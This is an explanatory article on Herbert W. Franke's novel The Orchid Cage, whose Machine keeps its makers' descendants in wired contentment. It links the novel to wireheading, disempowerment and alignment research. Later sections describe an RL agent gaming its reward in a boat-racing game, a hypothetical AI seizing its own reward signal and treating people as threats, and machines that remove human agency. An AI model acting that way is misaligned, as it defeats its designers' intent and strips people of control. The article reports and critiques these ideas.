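# Herbert W. Franke's The Orchid Cage: a novel about machines that keep their makers happy

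## Herbert W. Franke and the story of the novel

*The Orchid Cage* (in German *Der Orchideenkäfig*) is a short science-fiction novel by the Austrian physicist and writer Herbert W. Franke, first published in 1961. Human visitors to a distant planet explore an apparently dead city for sport and learn at the end that its builders' descendants are still alive. The descendants no longer think or act, and an automatic system called the Machine runs the city and keeps them content. Franke saves most of his explanations for the final chapters, so any account of the book has to give away the ending.

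Franke was born in Vienna on 14 May 1927 and died in Egling, near Munich, on 16 July 2022. He studied physics, mathematics, chemistry, psychology and philosophy in Vienna and took a doctorate in theoretical physics with a dissertation on electron optics. He received it in 1950 according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Franke, Herbert W*, or in 1951 according to the biography on Lehmanns' page for *The Orchid Cage*. He worked as a freelance writer from 1957. He also explored caves, and in 1952 he was the first to describe in theory how radiocarbon could date stalagmites. He began making computer graphics in the late 1950s and was among the earliest computer artists. From 1973 to 1997 he taught "cybernetic aesthetics" in Munich. Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback, in which a machine or an organism registers the effects of its actions and corrects its next step.

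Franke's first book of fiction, the story collection *Der grüne Komet* (The Green Comet), was published by Goldmann in Munich in 1960. In *The Beginning of German Post-War Science Fiction*, the literary scholar Hans Esselborn credits the Goldmann series with introducing Anglo-American science fiction to Germany and displacing an older kind of German futuristic novel. Franke also edited the series during the 1960s. LibraryThing's page for *The Orchid Cage* lists it as number 24 in the series. It followed his first novel, *Das Gedankennetz* (The Mind Net), later the same year. Most of Franke's early novels deal with political dictatorship. Esselborn sets *The Orchid Cage* slightly apart because caring paternalism keeps order in it, meaning that somebody decides for others, for their own good, without asking them.

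### Two teams and a dead city

The book has three parts and an epilogue. The Swedish bookseller Bokus lists the parts as the First, Second and Third Attempt. Each attempt ends with the destruction of the visitors' bodies, according to one reader's review on the Goodreads page for *Der Orchideenkäfig*. The reviews there give the fullest outline of the plot, but one reader dates the story to around the year 112,000 and another to ten thousand years from now.

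Two groups are competing to find out who once lived on the planet. The narrative mostly follows Al, a studious and cautious man who is curious but easily led. Don, the leader of Al's group, is domineering and sure of himself. Katia is Don's partner, and a genetics commission has approved the match. René, a secondary figure, has a feeling for machines that the others lack. In a passage that García (2022) quotes from the Spanish translation in *Modos de la distopía y representaciones de la técnica*, René understands machines as other people take in a piece of music, and where this understanding stops, he trusts that every impulse and rotation has a meaning. His ideal of perfection is a machine that sets its own program, and the visitors will encounter one.

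At first the planet seems like Earth, with a similar climate, gravity and length of day. In an early scene Katia smells thyme in the air, although the smell probably comes from something else. Then the visitors notice manufactured rocks and a dust over the whole surface that looks radioactive. According to García, their working theory is that an atomic war wrecked the environment and killed everyone. Don believes that intelligent creatures always annihilate one another when they reach the highest stage of evolution. He considers humanity the exception because it had started on germ and atomic warfare but stopped in time. He turns out to be wrong, at least about this planet.

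The city has three zones, which the visitors enter from the outside in. The outer ring holds buildings of ultra-modern technology. Inside it is a half-ruined town that looks medieval and, to the visitors, suspiciously human, and behind that is the centre. Finding a medieval town inside a modern one, the visitors wonder whether history here has run backwards. The old town is actually a projection, a kind of hologram, that hides an enormous control centre, according to Campoamor Stursberg in *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*.

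Getting that far is dangerous. The Bedlam Files' review of *The Orchid Cage* lists explosives, moving statues and flying debris among the early obstacles, and says that later ones affect the visitors' minds and their grip on reality. In another passage that García quotes, the visitors are still shaken by the forces stored in the batteries, condensers, wires and pipes. Any accident could set these devices to work again, whether or not the work still had a purpose. The factories do start up, and the automatons begin to intervene.

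The visitors reactivate some of the equipment themselves and learn from old archives that the builders looked human. Campoamor Stursberg treats this as the point where the contest turns into something more serious. The visitors now want to know how this civilisation developed and why it disappeared, and they begin to wonder whether survivors are hiding in structures deep underground.

### Why the visitors can die and come back

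The visitors' behavior is puzzling long before this. They are very careless and even kill one another, and the dead turn up again a little later with no explanation. Franke drops small hints but reveals only near the end that the figures walking through the city are artificial duplicates, operated by people who have never left Earth.

In the novel, physical travel to the stars has proved impracticable, so people send information instead. According to a note on LibraryThing, this information can build robotic explorers wherever it arrives. No matter makes the journey, so the new body has to be made from material at the destination. The operator stays at home, connected to a computer that carries sensations and experiences back and forth between human and duplicate. The operator sees the ruins, smells the thyme and feels the hard ground without being there. If something destroys the duplicate,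 the operator gets another one and returns.

Franke wanted the travel method to sound like physics. *“The Orchid Cage” at Springer*, by Art Meets Science, the foundation that looks after his legacy, describes it as instantaneous travel by transmitting information, with no transfer of matter or energy. The foundation compares this to quantum entanglement, the linkage between the states of separated particles. The comparison is loose, since in known physics entanglement cannot by itself carry a message. The foundation also concedes that it remains unclear how matter and energy turn into each other at the two ends. This hardly matters for the story, which only needs a body that is expendable to its owner.

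García points out that the planet is real even though the visitors are not really present. The damage they do there is permanent, while a player who dies loses only some time and perhaps the lead over the other team. Several Goodreads readers complain that the characters behave like spoilt children. One asks who would let such people loose on an unknown world to wreck it as they please, but grants that the revelation about the bodies puts all their earlier behaviour in a new light. The characters have grown up with adventures in which they cannot be harmed, so they treat the city as a playground.

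### The Earth they come from

Franke reveals the visitors' own society gradually, through what they take for granted. Campoamor Stursberg describes an Earth at the extreme of technical development, where human beings have declined into consumers of sensations. Science survives as a pastime, but people pursue it without curiosity and discover nothing new. The search for life in the cosmos has become a rather dull sport in which two or more teams race to find the remains of other civilisations. One Goodreads reader adds that hunting for planets is an ordinary amusement, while finding intelligent life is a rare and great honour.

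García, by contrast, describes the visitors as scientists through and through, who insist on a logical explanation for everything and whose real aim is to master whatever they find. The two descriptions can be combined. The visitors have the instruments, vocabulary and habits of research, but García too calls the expedition a sort of virtual-reality game. They still work like scientists but have lost most of their reasons for doing science. The archives matter because they give the visitors, perhaps for the first time, a question they want answered for its own sake.

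Earth is also very peaceful. Nobody has committed a murder there for ten thousand years, according to the reader who puts the story around the year 112,000. Yet the visitors from Earth kill people in the city as they shoot their way through another world, evidently because they do not count destroying a duplicate as killing anyone.

### The trial

Between the third attempt and the epilogue, the Machine puts the surviving visitors on trial for what they have done to the city. Art Meets Science describes the Machine as a local judge to whom vandals from Earth must answer, and says that a reader today would call it an artificial intelligence. One Goodreads reader regrets that the two worst-behaved men are missing from the trial, and takes the lesson to be that standing by while others do violence is as bad as doing it.

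Accounts of the outcome differ. The foundation Art Meets Science reports that the Machine condemns the visitors to death, which matters little to them because they are only duplicates. The foundation also quotes Esselborn's afterword to the 2024 English edition, in which the machines "let the visitors go because it had no data about their danger". The two statements cannot both be right if they describe the verdict.

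However, the two accounts may describe different moments. Esselborn explains that the program provided for no intervention in the surface regions of the city, and that the system learns only from what has actually happened. This fits the exploration better than the trial. If so, the machines left the visitors alone in the upper levels because nothing in their records marked the visitors as a threat, and acted once there was damage to register. A death sentence could still follow, which would agree with the report that all three attempts end in the loss of the bodies. But the foundation mentions the death sentence while announcing a stage performance based on motifs from the novel, so it could come from the play. Neither point is decisive, so both accounts are kept here.

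The verdict makes little difference to the people on Earth. If a duplicate is condemned, they lose a body they were always ready to lose, and if it is acquitted, it has no journey home to make. The Machine can establish what the people did, but it cannot reach them.

### The inhabitants, and what they imply for Earth

The visitors learn what became of the city's builders from the Machine during the trial, not from their own searching. The builders' descendants have changed into passive, plant-like beings, the "orchids" of the title, and threads supply them with pleasant feelings. The builders did not wipe themselves out, as Don's law would have it, and no other catastrophe destroyed them. The inhabitants appear only in these last pages. One Goodreads reader thinks this is a waste because they find the inhabitants' history much more interesting than the quarrels of bored humans, but the late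 appearance has a purpose, since it lets the reader share the visitors' assumption for most of the book that a silent city must be dead.

The ending also undercuts part of García's interpretation. García reads the planet as a sinister double of Earth, a warning of where atomic weapons lead, and writes of an intelligent species that has vanished while its machines run on. This accurately describes what the visitors fear, but the ending reveals something they had not considered, a species that avoided destroying itself, met all its needs and then gradually stopped doing anything at all. Don offers humanity's escape from nuclear war as proof that Earth is different, but that escape does not protect humanity from the same fate.

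According to the publisher's description on BookBeat's page for *Der Orchideenkäfig*, behind the adventures lies a threatening development that could also overtake human beings. The visitors are already partway there. They lie at home, connected to a computer that feeds them experiences, in a society that has lost interest in finding anything out. But they still move about, if only by proxy, they still compete and quarrel, and the archives can still make them curious, whereas the inhabitants need none of this to feel well.

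The epilogue returns to Earth, which has gone ten thousand years without a murder. It closes on a moral that one Goodreads reader gives as "Thou shalt thrive" and interprets as an attack on materialist utopias or possibly, since the book dates from 1961, as support for capitalism in the Cold War. Franke leaves little hope that the visitors will change course because of what they have seen. Esselborn finds the same mood in all of Franke's 1960s fiction, where the situation seems hopeless and the characters can only escape. His characters begin to resist only in the novels of the 1970s and 1980s.

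## The machines and the beings they keep happy

The plant-like inhabitants still feel, so some part of them must function as a nervous system. One reader on Goodreads calls them an unusual form of life that an artificial intelligence looks after. The German title combines the words for orchid and cage (*Käfig*). "Cage" is an odd word for their home, because a cage usually holds a creature that would otherwise leave, and they have no wish to go anywhere.

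### The Machine's argument

The publisher's description on BookBeat opens with a short exchange from the novel. One speaker asks what the threads are, and the other answers that "we" use them to supply pleasant impressions of calm, contentment, happiness and other things for which the visitors have no words. The first asks whether the inhabitants don't think. The other asks what they should think for, and adds, "Happiness comes only through feeling. Everything else disturbs." The speakers are unnamed, but the questions are clearly a visitor's, and the answers must come from the Machine or some part of it. Hans Esselborn lists "cube machines" that process data and act collectively among the novel's inventions, and the "we" would suit them.

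In the German original, the threads carry *Vorstellungen*, a word that normally means ideas or mental images. The inhabitants may therefore have something closer to a pleasant dream than to a bare sensation, but the Machine's next answer mentions only feeling.

The Machine's argument depends on a premise it neither states nor defends, that happiness is the only thing that matters for the inhabitants. It reasons that happiness comes only through feeling, that thinking is not feeling, and that whatever is not feeling disturbs happiness, so the inhabitants are better off without thought. The Machine already assumes the premise when it asks "what for?", because the question treats thinking as a tool. If thinking is only a tool for becoming happy, and the threads make the inhabitants happier, the question has no good answer. Someone who thinks it worthwhile to understand their own life, even when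 this is unpleasant, would reject the question.

The steps the Machine does state are also doubtful. People get a good deal of happiness from thinking, and the visitors become more animated once they find a real question in the archives. The Machine could reply that the threads can supply the same feeling without the archives, and within the novel this may well be true. But then "everything else disturbs" holds only for beings already connected to the threads, for whom any thought is an interruption.

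Contentment is harder for the Machine to provide. Being content with one's life ordinarily means, in part, judging that it is good enough, and a being that cannot think cannot judge anything. The threads may supply only the feeling that usually goes with the judgement. This is a form of wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain instead of through whatever normally brings it. A Spanish note on LibraryThing ranks the novel's world among the most implacable "rationalised hells" in science fiction. "Hell" is a strange word for a place where everybody feels well, but "rationalised" seems right.

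### From service to captivity

According to Art Meets Science, the planet's inhabitants created the Machine, which must mean the ancestors of the present inhabitants. Esselborn's afterword, which the foundation quotes, names several of the stages in between as part of a list of inventions that were new in 1961. The list includes completely automated production, the total supply of people by machines, and artificial intelligences that "this future society" developed into machines for ethics and for fulfilling wishes. Esselborn also describes the self-perfection of machines, up to the point of artificial intelligence, as one of the book's two central themes. Because he does not tell the planet's history, the order of the steps and the links between them are a reconstruction. The step of protection from danger is also a reconstruction, based on how the Machine treats intruders.

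Automated production probably came first, because everything else needs it. Factories that run without workers relieve people of labour, and few would object. Once machines also supply everything people need, nobody has to plan for shortages. People would still face accidents, illness and harm from one another, and a machine responsible for their welfare would have good reason to protect them from these too. Each step relieves people of a burden, but also leaves them with less occasion to look after themselves.

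As long as engineers maintain a machine, somebody knows how it works and can alter it. Once the machine maintains and improves itself, people no longer need that skill, and it could die out in a few generations. The Machine comes close to René's ideal of a machine that sets its own program, and its builders' descendants no longer have any say in that program.

A factory gives people the means to do what they want, whereas an ethics machine judges what they ought to want and a wish machine has to work out what they do want. People often wish for a thing because they expect it to make them feel better, so a wish machine that can produce the feeling directly may skip the thing. Thinking then becomes a nuisance, because a thinking mind keeps producing new wishes, and each is a small dissatisfaction until the machine grants it. This would explain why the Machine regards everything except feeling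 as a disturbance, although the published dialogue does not give this explanation.

No account of the novel describes a decision to live this way, and readers on Goodreads suggest different histories. One thinks that an intelligent species could come to regard pleasure as the only necessity and change its form accordingly, which would be something like a choice. Another takes the book to be about what a society becomes once it has met its basic needs, which sounds more like a gradual change that nobody decided on. The present inhabitants chose nothing in either version. Their ancestors could have agreed to an automatic factory, and later to a machine that repaired it, without being asked whether their descendants should stop thinking.

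Campoamor Stursberg writes that Franke, as an expert in cybernetics, knew that every advance has a point of no return, after which dependence is absolute. That point is hard to locate in the novel. People who have forgotten how to run a factory can learn it again, and with more effort they could probably learn to understand the machines again, but only if they want to. The point of no return therefore came no later than when the inhabitants lost the ability to want this, and it may have come much earlier without anyone noticing.

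The Machine does not seem to disobey anybody. It acts against the visitors, but they have no authority over it, and no account mentions it refusing an order from the builders or the inhabitants. In Franke's *The Mind Net*, published the same year, explorers use a computer to revive brains they have found preserved in an old laboratory, and the awakened consciousness takes control of everything and imposes itself on the humans. In *The Orchid Cage*, even a perfectly obedient Machine would carry on as before, because the only beings entitled to stop it cannot want it to stop.

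The Machine cannot stop keeping the species alive. García also sees a compulsion in the machinery's readiness to resume its work, but takes it as a sign of a death drive that leads the species to annihilation.

### Care in place of terror

Esselborn offers two explanations of what has gone wrong, one political and one technical. He gives the political one in an essay in *Literary Pioneer Herbert W. Franke*, where he argues that prosperity and new media can keep order more subtly than surveillance and terror, because consumption pacifies people and entertainment distracts them. Total provision may seem to make people happy, he writes, "but in reality it disempowers them". He connects this with the rise of the welfare state in both West and East. In his obituary of Franke in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023* (2023), he adds a biographical reason. Franke lived through the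 end of the Third Reich as a youth in the labour service and the army, then watched the affluent society of the West German "economic miracle" replace dictatorship.

The explanation about keeping order fits the visitors' peaceful Earth, with its endless amusements, better than it fits the city. Keeping order suggests a ruler who benefits and subjects who might otherwise rebel, and the city has neither. Even Esselborn's phrase "caring paternalism" describes the past better than the present, because the inhabitants no longer have any views for the Machine to ignore. It fits their ancestors, if the ethics machines were already deciding for people who could still have decided for themselves.

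The contrast between seeming happy and really being powerless is also a problem, because the inhabitants could be both truly happy and completely powerless. The Machine would presumably admit this. The disagreement is about whether powerlessness harms someone who will never mind it. Esselborn evidently thinks it does, but on the Machine's premise it cannot.

Two of Franke's later novels show populations that have not gone as far as the one in *The Orchid Cage*. In *The Ivory Tower* (1965), computers run an overpopulated society, and a group of rebels tries and fails to rouse people whom the system has relieved of all responsibility. Campoamor Stursberg remarks that if the rebels had succeeded, human dictators would only have replaced the computers. In *Zone Null* (1970), the few inhabitants of a sealed-off region live idly in a technological paradise, and their scientists carry out grotesque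 genetic experiments to give them new attractions. An expedition arrives from a rival "Free World" that looks like a military dictatorship, and Kirkus Reviews (1974) asked which society was more repressive. People in *Zone Null* still need something new to look at, a need that the threads have removed in *The Orchid Cage*. But Franke did not think that comfort always makes older methods of control unnecessary, and Esselborn's obituary stresses computer surveillance and manipulation in both later books.

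### A machine that learns only afterwards

Esselborn's technical explanation, from the afterword, is that Franke considers total care by autonomous machines a dead end "because the principle of automation itself has a fundamental flaw". The flaw is the lack of foresight that let the visitors into the city. The machines keep to the same course, which may be the wrong one, until something happens. Esselborn concludes that a changing reality calls for imagination, and says that Franke sets "creative innovation" against the static society in many of his works.

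Esselborn describes a simple feedback controller, a device from Franke's own field. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heating only after the room has become too cold. This delay matters little when disturbances are small and keep coming back, but a great deal when the first one is a group of armed strangers who treat the city as a playground.

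The same idea may explain the inhabitants even better than it explains the visitors. Suppose the Machine measures how content the inhabitants are and acts whenever the reading falls. Over many generations they think less and less but feel as well as before or better, so the Machine never acts. Contentment would then be a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for whatever the builders wanted. Esselborn's obituary of Franke describes a similar but more general danger, an order that freezes into a kind of entropy unless creativity and chance disturb it.

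However, the explanation is too strong as a claim about automation in general. The Machine lacks foresight, as do machines that only react, but other automated systems can look ahead. Since the 1950s, chess programs have compared the positions that possible moves would lead to. Such a program needs a model of what follows from each move and a way to score the results, but it does not have to lose a piece to find out that a move is bad. Today's AI agents also plan many steps before they act.

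The objection is still partly right, because a prediction is only as good as the model behind it. Visitors who cross space as pure information and acquire bodies on arrival might not fit any model the Machine could have. Franke would probably have made this point. Art Meets Science reports that he thought the future fundamentally unpredictable, because the universe contains real chance, which "refreshes" the world through innovation. But human beings have the same limitation. The visitors have imagination, and they still wrongly blame the silent city on an atomic war.

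Better foresight probably would not have freed the inhabitants either. If the Machine could predict much more but still cared only about pleasant feelings, it would recognise the visitors as a threat on arrival and stop them in the outer ring. If any of the inhabitants still had thoughts, it could tell which of them were likely to become restless and calm them sooner. It might also foresee that somebody would one day want to change its program, and take precautions. With this aim, every improvement in prediction would make it a better guard. The Machine already knows that the inhabitants have lost the ability to think, but when the visitor asks whether they think, it sees no reason why they should. Better forecasts would not give it a reason to regard this as a loss.

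The builders might have objected if they had learned what their descendants would become while they could still think and change the program, provided they wanted something besides pleasant feelings. Franke saw science fiction as offering similar foresight. In a passage that Esselborn quotes in the obituary, he describes it as a model in which the author works through the consequences of taking certain measures.

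Any such warning comes too late for the present inhabitants. If somebody cut the threads, the inhabitants would lose their happiness and still be unable to think, act or look after themselves. Anyone who wanted to help them would first have to keep the Machine running.

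## The novel compared with wireheading and misdirected AI

In 1953, a few years before Franke wrote the novel, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner accidentally did to a rat what the threads do by design. They were at McGill University, where researchers were studying the reticular formation, a brainstem network involved in arousal. Rats tended to avoid places where they had received a current in this network. But in one of Olds's rats, the electrode missed its target and ended up near the base of the forebrain, and this rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. Whenever the experimenters moved the spot, the rat shifted its search, as the neuroscientist Peter Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward*. Olds then trained it to press a lever that delivered the current.

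Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, compared different parts of the brain by letting rats press a lever. For three hours each press sent a brief current through the electrode, and for another half hour the lever did nothing. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they measured the share of half-minute intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. If a rat pressed more with the current on, stimulation at that point was rewarding, and if it pressed less, it was avoiding the stimulation. At many points the current made no difference. In the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, the effect was extreme. The academic news site The Conversation gives a rate of 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds.

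Shizgal describes a later rat that averaged more than 2,000 lever presses an hour for 26 hours, and others that crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever. In a 1965 experiment, rats starved because they pressed the lever when they could have been eating. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) write in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* that the rats of 1954 eventually died of exhaustion, but The Conversation reports that none died in the original experiments.

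An animal can repeat an action without enjoying it, although Olds called the places he had found "pleasure centers" and most people who watch such a rat assume that it feels good. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separate "wanting", which draws an animal towards something, from "liking", which people experience as pleasure when it reaches consciousness. The way a rat eats is a clue to what it likes, and stimulation at these points does not make it eat with more relish and may make it eat with less. Shizgal notes that other researchers dispute this interpretation, and that patients in early studies who could stimulate their own brains did describe pleasure. But some long-term drug users still crave a drug that no longer makes them feel good.

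Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1986 report on a woman who had electrodes implanted for chronic pain, one of which also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access, then demanded it back. The philosopher David Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, calls the lever-pressing rat "urgently miserable". That goes beyond the evidence, since a rat can't report how it feels, but the woman's case makes it easy to believe that one can crave stimulation without getting much happiness from it.

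Franke's inhabitants are almost the reverse of the rat. They press no lever and want nothing, and the threads give them calm and contentment rather than frenzy. The reader has to imagine liking without wanting, and the visitors have only the Machine's word that the inhabitants are content. Scientists could not be sure that a rat pressing a lever felt pleasure, and the visitors have even less evidence, because the inhabitants never act and so give no outward sign of how they feel. If the threads produced only craving, the Machine would be failing by its own standard.

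### Whose reward?

The word "wirehead" first appeared in Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" in 1969, eight years after the novel. The Conversation includes *The Orchid Cage* in its history of the idea, though it dates the book to 1963. In its summary, machines built to maximise human happiness remove every organ that might cause pain, until only pleasure centres are left. This summary makes the novel sound more like a modern AI parable than it is. The inhabitants descend from the planet's own builders, and other accounts of the book mention no order to maximise happiness. Later readers interpreted the novel as a parable about wireheading or about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value.

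In AI research, the word usually comes up in discussions of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them. The programmers choose a reward that they expect the program to earn by doing the task. In 2016 two researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for picking up items along the course. It learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items, and never finished the race. The Conversation gives the example of an imaginary kitchen robot that pours cleaning fluid down the sink because its reward depends on how much it uses.

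The Conversation calls both cases wireheading, but neither the program nor the robot tampers with its reward signal. Each earns its reward by following badly designed rules, which is better called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". An AI would be wireheading in the strict sense if it rewrote its own code to give itself the maximum reward, whatever happened in the kitchen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that, rather than fall into a stupor, such a system might put all its ability into protecting the source of its reward, and it could then see people as a threat.

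The wireheads in the novel are the inhabitants, and the Machine is the caretaker that administers their pleasure. The Machine does not tamper with its own reward. If it had seized its own reward signal, it would have no reason to care whether the threads worked and could let the inhabitants die, but it goes on looking after them. It is more like the kitchen robot, except that its target is contentment rather than cleaning fluid.

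### An invented example

An invented example shows how a caretaker could arrive at something like the threads without malice or malfunction. Suppose it has to choose among three ways of life for the people in its charge, and it scores each from 0 to 10 for pleasant feeling and for safety. The table also has a column for self-direction, meaning how far people run their own lives, but the designers at first leave this out of the total.

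| Way of life | Pleasant feeling | Safety | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run their own affairs | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Machines veto dangerous choices | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Permanent stimulation | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the caretaker counts only feeling and safety, the totals from top to bottom are 11, 16 and 20, so it picks permanent stimulation. It has added correctly and deceived nobody. If self-direction counts as much as each of the other two, the totals are 20, 22 and 20, and the caretaker picks a life in which machines veto dangerous choices. If self-direction counts double, the totals are 29, 28 and 20, and the caretaker lets people run their own affairs. If it counts half, the totals are 15.5, 19 and 20, and the caretaker picks permanent stimulation again.

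Adding the missing value is therefore not enough, because the result depends on its weight, and the example leaves open who should set it. The designers could, but they would be deciding for descendants who may disagree. The people under the caretaker's care could vote, but the caretaker influences how they feel, which may affect their votes. Once they are under permanent stimulation, they can no longer ask for a different weight. The designers could instead forbid any way of life that people cannot later leave. That would rule out the threads, but somebody would still have to decide on the ban and check that people could leave. Measuring self-direction is also a problem. If the caretaker does it by asking people whether they feel in charge, it can raise the score by giving them that feeling.

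Applying the example to the novel means treating contentment as a proxy goal and assuming that the builders wanted more than they told the Machine to aim for. No account of the book establishes that they did. If the builders cared only about feeling good, the Machine did what they wanted, and anyone who dislikes the result is objecting to the builders' goal.

### Robots that forbid and a machine that people choose

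The middle row of the table is roughly the world of Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), although people there would score much lower than 6 for self-direction. The robots have orders to serve, obey and protect people, but in practice protection comes first. Almost any activity can injure somebody, so the robots do everything themselves and forbid people to take risks. People still know what they have lost, and it makes them miserable. The robots treat this misery as one more harm to prevent. They operate on the brain of the inventor who tries to stop them, and he wakes up content. Williamson shows a caretaker moving from keeping people out of danger to altering them so that they do not mind the restrictions, a step that is missing from Franke's ending.

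In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine. Scientists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you do not know that they are unreal. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and thinks you should not. He argues that people want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas somebody in the tank is an "indeterminate blob". His last reason is that the machine would confine them to a reality made by human beings.

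Nobody asked the inhabitants Nozick's question, and they may also get less than his machine would give them. His machine simulates a whole life, with projects, people and things to think about, while the threads provide only pleasant feelings, perhaps with some images.

### The case for the inhabitants' life

A hedonist, who holds that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings make a life go well or badly, can make a good case that the inhabitants' lives go well. They feel well all the time, they do not grieve or fear death, and all their wishes are met. Nobody on Franke's Earth can say the same, least of all its bored planet-hunters. An observer who finds the inhabitants' life degrading is reporting their own feeling, which may have evolved because restless creatures left more offspring. Pearce argues that natural selection did not set the normal range of human moods to promote human welfare,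 so its being natural is no reason to keep it. Reluctance to enter Nozick's tank may show little more than attachment to the life one already has. The inhabitants already live connected to the threads, and anyone who wanted to disconnect them would have to explain who would benefit.

If a critic objects that a life of pleasure lacks friendship or achievement, the hedonist can offer the experience of these too. The Conversation describes a 1975 philosophy paper that imagines warehouses full of people in "pleasure helmets", and then a "super-pleasure helmet" that also simulates writing a symphony or meeting God. The paper's author finds nothing objectionable in this, reasoning that "perfect seeming is the same as being".

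Pearce, who has argued for engineered happiness since the 1990s, would not defend the inhabitants, because he wants to raise the ordinary level of well-being while leaving thought, motivation and social life intact. His own example of how the project could go wrong is a creature that passively feels good and has no motivation to engage with its surroundings. But he rejects the comparison between happy people and reward-hacking AI. He argues that an AI's reward stands in for an aim its designers had, whereas pleasure is an organism's own evaluation of its state, so there is no outside aim that it could fail to match. This may be right about people, but the Machine did have designers and may well have missed their aim.

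Consent is the most obvious thing missing from the inhabitants' life. Someone who enters Nozick's tank has at least agreed to it. The hedonist can answer that nobody agrees to the nature they are born with, including a tendency to depression. That is true, but parents normally also pass on the ability to judge and reject an upbringing. The inhabitants inherit a condition that prevents them from ever judging it, so their lack of complaint is no evidence that they accept it.

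It is harder to object that the inhabitants have lost their autonomy, because that loss fell mainly on earlier generations. A hedonist could admit that those generations were wronged and still insist that the present inhabitants should stay connected. That seems right, but it is only a reason to look after such beings once they exist, not a reason to produce them.

Whether the inhabitants have lost contact with reality in Nozick's sense depends on what the threads carry. If they carry images of a life that nobody is living, they may deceive the inhabitants, and Nozick's complaint applies. If they carry only feeling, the inhabitants have no beliefs and so cannot be deceived. The hedonist can then dismiss the charge of deception, but the inhabitants look even more like Nozick's blob.

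These replies will not persuade someone who is certain that only feeling counts, but even that person should worry about how fragile the arrangement is. The inhabitants cannot notice a fault in the Machine, repair it or leave, so all their future happiness depends on one system, which failed to keep out a handful of tourists. Even a strict hedonist should therefore want someone in the city to be awake and able to deal with faults.

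### Comfort without influence

Turchin and Denkenberger argued in 2018 that cheaper and stronger ways of stimulating the brain's reward system could lead people to stop working, having children and looking after their health, and that this might contribute to the decline of civilisation. They thought it very unlikely that the technology alone would cause human extinction. Societies had coped with dangerous addictions before, because these spread slowly or affected only a small part of the population. The danger they describe is mostly neglect, which the Machine prevents by doing all the work itself. The novel is therefore a test of whether anything is wrong with mass wireheading when something else keeps the wireheads alive.

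*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to how the builders' descendants may have lost control, although pleasure plays little part in its argument. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because their work is needed. If AI does the work better, both kinds of influence shrink, even if no AI plots against anyone. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

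People might lose their say but remain rich, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They might also end up unable to meet even their basic needs. The novel's inhabitants have no say and still get everything they need. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would last, because in their account a system that no longer needs people tends to drift away from what people want. The Machine needs nothing from the inhabitants and serves them anyway, and it has no competitor that could gain by spending the same resources on something else. Franke was more optimistic here than they are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while human influence declines. The novel depends on a similar assumption, since a long early breakdown would have forced the builders' descendants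 to relearn how to look after themselves.

OpenAI's guidelines include something like the table's third column. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It lists human agency and care as separate values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, and honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and doing work that people can rely on.

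The Machine works reliably, so it would meet part of the definition of care, but it would fail completely on agency. It would also have trouble with faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, because the inhabitants no longer intend anything. OpenAI's models mostly deal with people who can still object, and the document describes how the company wants its models to behave, not how they do behave. Treating agency as a separate value keeps it distinct from a general concern for people's comfort, but how much it should count in a particular case is still a matter of judgement. For example, someone who asks an assistant to take over all their decisions is making a choice, but if the assistant agrees, they will make fewer choices afterwards.

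## Publication, adaptations and critics

*The Orchid Cage* has a fuller publication history in German than in English, the language in which Nozick, Bostrom and most AI researchers write. It seems to have appeared in English only twice, in 1973 and 2024.

### Editions and translations

Goldmann published the novel in Munich in 1961 and again in 1963. Author Wars, a database of book editions, lists the 1963 volume as the first paperback, with 174 pages and a price of 2.40 marks, but the SF Encyclopedia lists the 1961 edition as a paperback too. Goldmann printed 20,000 copies in 1963, according to its 1982 edition, though this is not a sales figure. Author Wars lists the 1982 edition as the second printing, which suggests that Goldmann did not reprint the paperback for nineteen years.

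The Budapest publisher Táncsics brought out a Hungarian translation in 1970 as *Az orchideák bolygója*, "The Planet of the Orchids", according to Author Wars' *Az orchideák bolygója*, and Phoenix later reissued it. In November 1973 the American paperback house DAW Books published Christine Priest's English translation as number 79 in its list, for 95 cents. Priest's translation of *The Mind Net* followed in 1974. The blog Science Fiction Ruminations (2016) reproduces DAW's back cover, which calls the book "one of the most discussed science fiction novels of modern Europe" and says it exists in many languages. This was advertising for an author few Americans knew, and the claim about Europe seems doubtful because the German paperback went nineteen years without a reprint.

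Martínez Roca published the Spanish edition, *La caja de las orquídeas*, in Barcelona in 1978, and García names Mireia Bofill as the translator. *Caja* means "box" rather than "cage" (*jaula*), so the Spanish title loses the hint of captivity.

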